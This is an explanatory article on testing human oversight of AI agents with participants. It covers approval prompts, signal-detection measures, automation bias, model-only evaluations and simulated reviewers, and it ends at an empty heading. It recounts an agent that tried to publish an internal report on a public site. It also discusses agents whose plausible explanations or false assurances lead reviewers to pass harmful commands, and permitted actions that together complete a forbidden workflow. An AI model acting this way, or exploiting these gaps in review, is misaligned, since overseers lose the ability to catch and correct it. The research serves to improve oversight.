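# Testing human oversight of AI agents with human participants

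## What is tested when a person oversees an AI agent

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person follows what the agent does and can step in when something goes wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites. The reviewer is the person whose job is to notice the agent's errors or harmful actions and intervene. Many organisations treat the reviewer as a safeguard, sometimes the last one, and European law requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

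Researchers can test whether human oversight works by giving participants an agent to oversee, deliberately placing errors or harmful actions in its work, and counting how many the participants stop. These are called seeded failures, and the researchers know the right answer for each one. The count depends on the reviewer, the agent, the interface between them and the working conditions. An alert reviewer may do badly with an unreadable interface, and a good interface may help little if the reviewer has four seconds per decision. The test therefore evaluates all four together, as a reviewer-agent system.

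### A developer and a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a fault in a company's billing software. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a setting called Manual mode, in which the agent reads files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. Each time it stops, the developer sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that action.

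Most of an agent's actions are routine, but a few are not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent used inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Software blocked the attempt. In Manual mode, the developer would have had to decide whether to allow it, and the decision would have depended on whether the prompt showed the destination clearly, whether the developer knew that the site was public, and how many harmless prompts had come before.

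In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that any result reported for an AI agent belongs to the whole configured system, because changing the commands available to a model can alter the outcome even if the model stays the same. They write this system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permission rules), E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates the task. However, the person who reviews the agent need not be the one who grants it authority. A study of a reviewer-agent system also has to measure the reviewer's own performance.

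Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode instead of Manual mode. Enterprise sessions still start in Manual mode. In auto mode, an automated monitor (a separate AI model that checks an agent's actions and can block or flag them) takes over approvals from the person. The person still reviews the agent's work, but at a later point.

### Approving, watching and checking

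A person can review an agent's work before each action, during the run, or after the work is done. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, includes a similar division by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg: human approval of an output ("in the loop"), monitoring with the ability to intervene ("on the loop"), and review of an output after someone contests it. For testing, the important differences are what the reviewer sees and what they can still undo.

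**Approving single actions.** The reviewer sees one proposed command before it runs, so a refusal prevents its whole effect. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) regards real-time oversight as the critical window because a person can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. But when a reviewer judges each command separately, Zhu and Cai point out, a sequence of individually permitted calls can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. A developer might allow an agent to copy a settings file into a folder and, twenty prompts later, allow it to upload the folder, without connecting the two. Zhu and Cai add that approval can also fail because prompts come too often, use language that is too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered.

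When a reviewer watches a run, the agent proceeds without asking. The reviewer follows its trace, the record of its steps and stated reasons, and interrupts if something looks wrong. The reviewer sees each action in context, but everything before the interruption has already taken effect, and how much of it can be reversed depends on the tools. Claude Code, for example, saves a snapshot of the code before each user prompt, and the developer can rewind to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding undoes edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made to files through shell commands, and usually not edits by subsidiary agents. A directory deleted through a shell command may therefore be lost unless the developer also keeps the project under version control, which records successive states of the code.

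As developers gain experience, many stop approving each of the agent's actions and watch it work instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users stepping in when it matters. That may be right, but an interruption is weak evidence that the user caught an error. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, the largest group, 32%, were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were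 because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. The figures do not show how many harmful actions these users let pass.

**Checking finished work.** The reviewer sees a finished result, which in programming is usually a diff (a line-by-line display of what changed) with the results of automatic tests. Anthropic reports that agents at the robotics company Nuro work overnight and engineers review the finished proposals in the morning. The reviewer can read a proposal at leisure and reject all of it before it joins the main code. Zhu and Cai regard software as an unusually favourable field for this reason, though they add that tests capture only part of the intended behaviour, and that tests the agent wrote itself can be based on its mistaken assumptions. A silent defect is an error that raises no warning and passes the available automatic checks, and checking finished work is the last chance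 to find it. Rejecting the code does not undo side effects, such as an email the agent sent or a password it leaked during the night.

Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon so far. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions individually, with little context. It also doesn't measure damage, and one irreversible action can matter more than a great many harmless edits.

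### Monitoring and intervention

In all of these settings, the reviewer has to monitor the agent and intervene when necessary, and can fail at either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework on this distinction. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The process is a loop in which the overseer gathers information, assesses the risk, decides and acts, and the action changes what there is to monitor next.

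For monitoring to work in this framework, the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For the misdirected report, the prompt would have to show the address of the public site, and the developer would have to notice that address inside a long command and understand that the report was not for outsiders.

Intervention has two further preconditions, capability and feasibility. Capability means that the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation correctly and, where several people share the job, coordinates with the others. Feasibility means that some action would address the risk without unacceptable downsides. A reviewer can easily refuse an upload, but halting a database conversion halfway might do more damage than letting it finish. Even a reviewer who sees the problem clearly may then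 have no good option.

When a harmful action gets through, oversight may therefore have failed at any of five points. These failures need different fixes, but recording only whether the participant clicked "allow" does not show which one occurred. For example, a clearer prompt helps people detect a harmful action, but it does not help a junior employee who is afraid to stop a senior colleague's agent.

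Gaube and colleagues also separate three levels of ambition for oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding level, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. Synergy matters for measurement because reviewers can make results worse by rejecting correct work, which adds errors that the agent did not make.

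### Four conditions for effective oversight

In an older account, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk. They propose four conditions, which they regard as jointly necessary and sufficient for a person to be able to do this.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work.
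- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes this condition, and so may the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person cannot help but let the mind wander.
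- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to mitigate the risk. An overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overrides high rankings of applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, and is still ineffective in the respect that counts.

Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to consist of the first three conditions together, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if a company gives a reviewer prompts that the reviewer cannot understand, the reviewer is neither effective nor responsible for the harm that follows.

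The conditions overlap with the later framework, since monitoring requires epistemic access and intervention requires causal power. Self-control and intentions matter for both, but experimenters can easily overlook them because a paid participant in a short session is usually awake and has no stake in the result. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer also uses the system to get work done. The developer with the billing software has this conflict, because every refusal delays the repair the developer wants.

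Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions for effective oversight vague. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the context, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree without saying how much is enough. Designers can use the conditions to decide what to look for, but finding out how well a given reviewer performs requires counting the reviewer's successes and failures.

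### Counting what the reviewer stops

Each review of an action has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Catch | Miss |
| Acceptable action | False alarm | Correct pass |

The catch rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops. The other two rates are 1 − H and 1 − F, so H and F are enough to describe the reviewer's accuracy on this kind of task.

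Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint sounds and lights, helps interpret the pair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every action arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful actions arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some harmful actions arouse less suspicion than some harmless ones. The reviewer stops an action whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Performance depends on how far apart the two ranges are and where the reviewer sets the threshold.

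Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for both:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the reviewer's average suspicion for harmful actions and for acceptable ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The reviewer is reluctant to stop actions when c is positive and stops them readily when c is negative. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

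For example, a reviewer might see 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, is then 1%. If the reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. These values mean that the reviewer distinguishes harmful from harmless actions fairly well and leans towards letting actions pass. The reviewer stops 6 of the 10 harmful actions and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one stop in nine is justified.

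That last figure follows from the base rate, p. The justified share of stops is pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]. If 10% of actions were harmful instead of 1%, the same reviewer would be right in 57% of stops. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the reviewer would be right in about one stop in 84. The reviewer is equally skilled in all of these cases, but a person whose objections nearly always turn out to be groundless has a reason to object less.

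The next table sets this reviewer beside two invented colleagues who see the same 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | Justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 6 | about 50 | 1 in 9 |
| Refuses 60% of actions at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 | 6 | 594 | 1 in 100 |
| Equally perceptive, quicker to refuse | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0 | about 8 | about 168 | 1 in 21 |

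The person who refuses at random looks as good as the first reviewer if we judge by catch rate alone. The quicker refuser looks much better than either, but notices nothing that the first reviewer misses and simply needs less suspicion to stop an action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the extreme case of someone who answers "yes" to every face in a memory test and so recognises 100% of the faces studied earlier. A study that shows participants only harmful actions cannot separate better detection from a greater readiness to refuse. It also needs to include acceptable actions and report what participants did with them.

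An overall approval rate is no more informative, because when harmful actions are rare, careful and careless people both approve nearly everything. The perceptive reviewer in the example approves 94%. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and took this as a sign that many approve by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of plans. That contrast suggests reflexive approval more strongly, but a plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command does.

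Problems with d′ and c also have different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in the 1940s radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-ray differently. Differences in criterion were partly responsible, and radiologists later learned to go through all images with a low threshold first and then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. If a reviewer of AI agents has a low d′, the reviewer needs better information or more skill. A high c may come from the workplace. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they override a system may refrain from overriding it.

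Both formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and acceptable actions. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. It can be tested with graded ratings of suspicion, but not with simple allow-or-refuse decisions. When each participant sees only a few harmful actions, some may stop all of them, for example ten out of ten, and z is infinite for a catch rate of 100%. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and of false alarms and 1 to the number of harmful and of acceptable actions, which turns ten out of ten into 95%. With so few harmful actions per person, any individual d′ is still only a rough estimate.

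### What earlier automation research found

Most of these difficulties are older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where automatic control had taken over operators' routine work. She argued that designers saw operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but left them the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. Operators were left mainly to watch the machine and take over when it failed. People are bad at watching when little happens, and taking over requires skills that fade without practice, in circumstances that are likely to be unusual. Bainbridge also found it odd to ask operators to check a system that was installed because it did the job better than they did. A developer who reviews code from an agent that programs faster, and perhaps better, is in a very similar position, although the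 developer can often stop and think, while a plant operator had to act within minutes.

Such checking can break down through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. A definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues describes it as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is most likely with systems that work well, because attention is then more useful elsewhere, and a long run without bad consequences can turn it into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Automation bias affects signal detection measures. Suppose the reviewer in the example inspects only every second action and approves the rest unchecked. The catch rate falls to 30% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%, so c rises from 0.7 to about 1.2 because the reviewer objects less often.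 But d′ also drops, from 1.9 to about 1.4, even though the reviewer is as perceptive as before when they do inspect an action. A low d′ in a study may therefore mean that participants could not recognise the harmful actions, or that they had stopped reading the prompts. To tell which, researchers need a separate record of attention, such as the time spent on each decision.

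## Why most safety evaluations test the model alone

Most safety evaluations of AI systems have no human participants, so they cannot show how much human reviewers would stop. Evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, score its answers, often with software, and report the result as a property of the model.

### What reviews of the field counted

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, including whether they rely on it too much and how well they and the system perform together. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability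 evaluation measures how often the system produces false statements, an interaction evaluation measures whether readers believe them, and a systemic evaluation tests for changes in public knowledge or trust in the media. Tests of a reviewer-agent system belong to the human interaction layer.

Weidinger and colleagues then gathered all the evaluations of social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative AI system. Most were in the capability layer, and the review describes evaluations in the other two layers as rare. The collection was limited to work that they and their reviewers knew of, so it may have missed work in fields such as aviation psychology. It also predates the wide use of AI agents.

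*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review of 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied ways of evaluating agents. About 83% of the papers used technical measures such as task success and speed, and about 30% used human-centred measures. Only about 15% used both, and about 5% measured anything over a longer period. The review also reports human-centred measures in about 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers, but these figures cannot both exceed the overall 30% if every paper belongs to one of the two groups.

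Even 30% overstates how often researchers test oversight, because the human-centred category includes trust and usability. A questionnaire asking whether users trusted the agent would count, although it does not measure whether they caught its errors. Neither review reports a separate figure for studies that measure how often reviewers catch errors.

### Raters and participants

Many evaluations involve people, but only as judges of the model's output. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish these outside assessors from people who are part of the system being tested. As an example of outside assessors, they cite domain experts whom Google asked to judge whether its models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about weapons. Nobody measured what the experts would have done with the answers. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make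 a model misbehave, has a similar limit because the exercise usually ends once harmful output appears.

The same distinction applies to oversight. In the earlier example, an agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site. A rater who reads the trace afterwards labels the upload harmful, and the evaluators count it against the agent. In an oversight study, the upload would be a seeded failure, and the researchers would record whether the participant refuses it. The evaluators treat the rater's judgment as the correct answer, while the researchers test the participant's judgment. Hiring more raters makes the labels more reliable but does not measure how often a reviewer at work would have stopped the upload.

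Vaccaro and colleagues are mainly concerned with misuse. They call for trials of "uplift", the increase in what a person can do with a model's help. These trials are also the nearest precedent for oversight studies.

### Why evaluators leave people out

The best evidence on causes comes from Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Respondents rated how much different barriers had affected their own research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. In every discipline the survey compared, respondents valued such research more than they practised it, so indifference is not the main explanation.

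Studies with human participants can cost far more than computational ones. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of human-AI interaction estimated to cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These figures come from two people. The abandoned study used neuroscience methods, so a study in which programmers review an agent's commands should cost less, but researchers would still have to pay the programmers.

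Recruitment takes time as well as money. For a study of weapons-related risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 invitations, over 2,000 registrations and, after manual vetting, 527 usable red teams. Crowdworkers are easier to find, but they may not resemble the people who will do the reviewing. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues had to recruit in several rounds because scam respondents had claimed the required qualifications.

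Ethics review adds delay. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2025) describes the underlying difficulty of studying harmful interactions without harming participants. This matters less for an oversight study in which the agent works on a copy of a company's software, because a participant who approves a deletion destroys nothing. The researchers still have to conceal the seeded failures and explain them afterwards. In the survey, ethics compliance averaged only 1.0 as a barrier. Technical researchers rated it 1.6, while sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting and work with people more often, rated it 0.67, so part of the burden may be unfamiliarity with the process. Some companies and non-profits face a different problem, because they have no formal ethics review to apply to.

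Even a well-funded study may finish too late. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that leading models change from week to week, while a large study with people can take months to plan, run and analyse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study as a threat to validity and recommends fixing the version. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the developer may have replaced the agent by the time the result is published. The oversight arrangement can change just as quickly. A study of approval prompts in Claude Code that began in spring 2026 might not have reported until after Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans.

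Evaluators also want scores that they can reproduce and compare. A developer can run the same thousand tasks on two models and publish both results. Tests with human reviewers are harder to repeat, because groups differ in skill and mood, and a person who has seen a seeded failure will look for it the next time. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance in their count partly to a preference for measures that suit automation and leaderboards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or solely on the share of outputs in one of two categories, such as safe and unsafe. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most, at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

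Confidentiality makes it harder to recruit outside participants before a model is released. Developers can use their own staff, as Meta did for a cybersecurity study with 62 internal volunteers. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, warns that AI company employees may have more technical skill than the people whose behaviour the study is meant to represent. The same problem would arise if a company's engineers stood in for its customers' reviewers. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from completed studies. Of the nine evaluations of harmful uses that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four did not disclose the number of participants and only one released its data. Confidentiality does not always prevent testing with participants before release, since the weapons study with 527 red teams used a model that its developer had not yet released.

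Training also affects which methods evaluators choose. Technical researchers in the survey rated uncertainty about methods as a larger barrier than sociotechnical researchers did (1.9 against 0.87) and were more inclined to use existing datasets. Several interviewees had supervisors or institutions that discouraged work with human participants or did not value it. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference and acknowledge that the strongest sceptics are probably missing from the sample. Habit and training may therefore matter more than these averages suggest.

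### The missing requirement

Evaluators might overcome these obstacles if a regulator, customer or funder required them to, but the guidance public institutions have produced so far concentrates on automated tests. A prominent example is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* advises independent evaluators and covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the responses.

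The network says it made this choice because automated evaluations scale well, apply the same procedure to different models, and are likely to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. It leaves uplift studies and evaluations of agents outside the document's scope, refers readers to guidance elsewhere, and says that it may address these areas later. It does not list studies of people overseeing agents even among the exclusions. This suggests that institutions are doing other work first, but does not mean that they have rejected human studies. The network also acknowledges that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

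*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that other fields broadened their testing because of new venues, funding and mandates, not goodwill. It compares AI evaluation with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration's 1993 guideline on sex differences in drug trials made including women a standing expectation. A mandate to include human participants in AI evaluations could still produce poor studies. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make a study look valid without designing it so that it can answer the question. For example, a developer could satisfy a badly written rule by asking ten employees whether they felt in control of the agent.

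### What model-only testing can and cannot show

Model-only testing would be worth doing even if human studies were cheap. Developers can repeat it after every change and compare models on identical tasks. They can also instruct an agent to attempt sabotage thousands of times in an isolated environment without exposing anyone to the consequences. Oversight studies depend on these tests, because researchers need to know which harmful actions an agent takes, and how often, to choose realistic failures to seed. If an agent almost never acts harmfully, its reviewer also has few harmful actions to stop. Weidinger and colleagues consider capability evaluation essential but not sufficient to establish safety.

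The limit can be stated exactly. With a base rate p and a catch rate H, the share of all actions that are harmful and get through is

p × (1 − H).

A model-only test can estimate p but provides no information about H, because H depends on how the agent's errors look to a particular reviewer under particular conditions.

Suppose two agents pass all of a developer's safety tests, which allow harmful actions in at most 1% of cases. Agent A attempts harmful actions in 1% of cases, but they look odd and reviewers stop 80% of them. Agent B attempts them in only 0.5% of cases, but it gives a fluent and plausible reason each time, and reviewers stop 20%. Over 100,000 actions, A attempts 1,000 harmful ones and 200 get through, while B attempts 500 and 400 get through. If the harmful actions are equally serious, B does twice as much harm as A once a reviewer is involved, despite its better test score.

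The developer could add an automated test for persuasive language, but it would not show whether B's explanations persuade reviewers. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that measuring how a model's output affects people requires human participants, although the output itself can be classified without them. The test might flag explanations from B that experienced reviewers ignore, or pass a dry technical explanation that they find convincing.

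The developer also cannot reuse H from a study of agent A, because B's errors are different and rarer, and their rarity may make reviewers less attentive. Reducing p can therefore also lower H, and measuring by how much requires an experiment with B.

Research on explainable AI shows the risk of assuming how people will respond. Bo and colleagues recount that researchers developed explanations of models' outputs because they assumed transparency would help people work with the models, but that later experiments found explanations could increase over-reliance and worsen decisions.

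Benchmark scores can be incomplete even as descriptions of the AI system. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on how the user accesses it and whether it can search the web. Benchmarks often test only one access route, generally one that ordinary users do not use, so a reviewer may oversee a system that differs from the one in the published test.

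### Simulated reviewers

Researchers can keep the speed of automated testing by replacing the human reviewer with a language model. This simulated reviewer receives the same approval prompts or traces as a person and answers "allow" or "refuse", and researchers calculate its catch rate and false alarm rate. The simulated reviewer may run on the same software as an automated monitor, but it should miss the harmful actions that a person would miss, whereas a monitor should catch as many as possible.

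Ibrahim and colleagues consider simulated users especially useful where an experiment with real people would be hard to justify ethically. Simulations also let researchers control how an interaction unfolds, which would vary between real participants. Existing simulated users range from models given a demographic description to models informed by long interviews with real individuals. Their accuracy and diversity are still uncertain, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that they misrepresent marginalised groups and make members of those groups seem too alike.

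Models are also hard to use as stand-ins for human reviewers because much of what affects a reviewer is not text. Researchers can instruct a model to act as a tired reviewer with four seconds, but the model is not tired and may process the whole trace anyway. Human and AI judges respond differently to debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides, so researchers cannot assume that the same arguments would persuade both.

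Before simulated reviewers could replace people, researchers would have to show that the simulation predicts which harmful actions people miss and which harmless ones they refuse, as well as matching their average success rate. Suppose people and simulated reviewers each stop 60% of harmful actions, but their successes are unrelated. They would then reach the same decision on only 52% of those actions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who used the simulation to find the errors people miss would fix many that people already catch.

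A simulation of human reviewers would also have to respond to changes in conditions as people do. If a new interface raises people's catch rate from 40% to 60%, the simulation should show a similar gain, and its catch rate should fall under time pressure about as much as theirs does. It should also match the spread between reviewers, because an organisation whose reviewers catch anywhere from 20% to 90% of failures needs to know about the weakest. Researchers would have to check this on agents and failures they had not used to build the simulation, because one fitted to one agent's clumsy errors might not predict how well people catch the next agent's plausible ones. Until a simulation passes these checks, it is better suited to trying out a study's materials or finding cases worth showing to people than to estimating the catch rate.

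### Using human experiments to validate cheaper tests

Ibrahim and colleagues propose a more modest way to reduce testing with people. Researchers first run experiments with participants to test whether a particular model behaviour changes what people do. If it does, researchers can then look for that behaviour with a static test, which needs no participants and can run on every new model.

An oversight experiment might vary whether an agent accompanies a harmful command with a false assurance that it has already checked the command. If reviewers miss many more harmful commands when they see the assurance, developers can count how often later agents give false assurances. That count is meaningful because the experiment has linked false assurances to missed harmful commands. This goes further than the International Network's advice to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative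 sample. That check measures whether software and people agree about an output, but not whether the output misleads a reviewer.

For uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that predicts the result of a human study from a model's benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted risk crosses a threshold. Fitting the equation requires comparable human results for many models, but the nine evaluations on their list used different tasks and measures. They also discuss choosing safe tasks to stand in for dangerous ones, and give the example of requiring a substitute to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar held-out tasks. That is a low standard for a safety decision, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

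A validated test can also stop working. If developers train an agent to avoid false assurances, the count will fall, but the agent may mislead reviewers in a way the original experiment did not include. The forecast would then show low risk and give no reason to order a new trial. Some human studies would therefore have to run on a fixed schedule, whatever the cheaper tests predict.

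## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Many commercial agents ask people to approve actions one at a time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

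When an agent proposes an action, an approval prompt shows it to a person, who reads it, works out what it would do, compares that with what they wanted, and approves or rejects it. A failure at any of these steps can let a harmful action through.

### From the proposal to the click

Some actions never reach the person, because developers can turn prompts off or tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had done one or the other for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Such reports come from people who had a problem or went looking for one, so they show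 how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

When a prompt does appear, many people do not read all of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

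Being careful with code does not seem to make developers careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents.

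Prompts usually show a command and not its effects, so even a person who reads the whole prompt has to work out what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script gives the script's name, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how the missing information affects approvals. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the acceptable ones. Another 20 also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. A third group saw those details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved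 32.5% of the unsafe requests and 87.5% of the acceptable ones, and took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16.

The group that saw the full log was somewhat better at telling unsafe requests from acceptable ones than the group that saw the conventional prompt (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6). It was also more willing to refuse requests (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.35), which accounts for most of the additional unsafe requests it caught. These values were calculated from each group's pooled decisions and are rough, since each group had only 20 people.

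The reviewer next compares the consequence with what the user wanted. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file containing the underlying invoices. The tool is permitted and the recipient is correct, so the reviewer can see the problem only by remembering the restriction and knowing what is in the file.

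People also approve unrequested actions when the prompt is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds read plain-language prompts and approve or deny each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce the user's trip publicly. Some approvals of excess actions may not be mistakes. A participant offered $12 travel insurance might decide to buy it, and Yan's scoring would still count that as a failure to block.

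A click to approve or refuse an action can fail to express what the person decided. A refusal stops one action, but the agent may pursue the same end by another route, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. An approval can also cover too much, because a person who chooses "yes, and don't ask again" is approving future commands they have not seen.

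### Habituation to prompts

Habituation means that people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. A third of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Approval rates are high and may have risen. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Users may have become less attentive, or agents may be proposing fewer bad actions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which prompts users should have refused.

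### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

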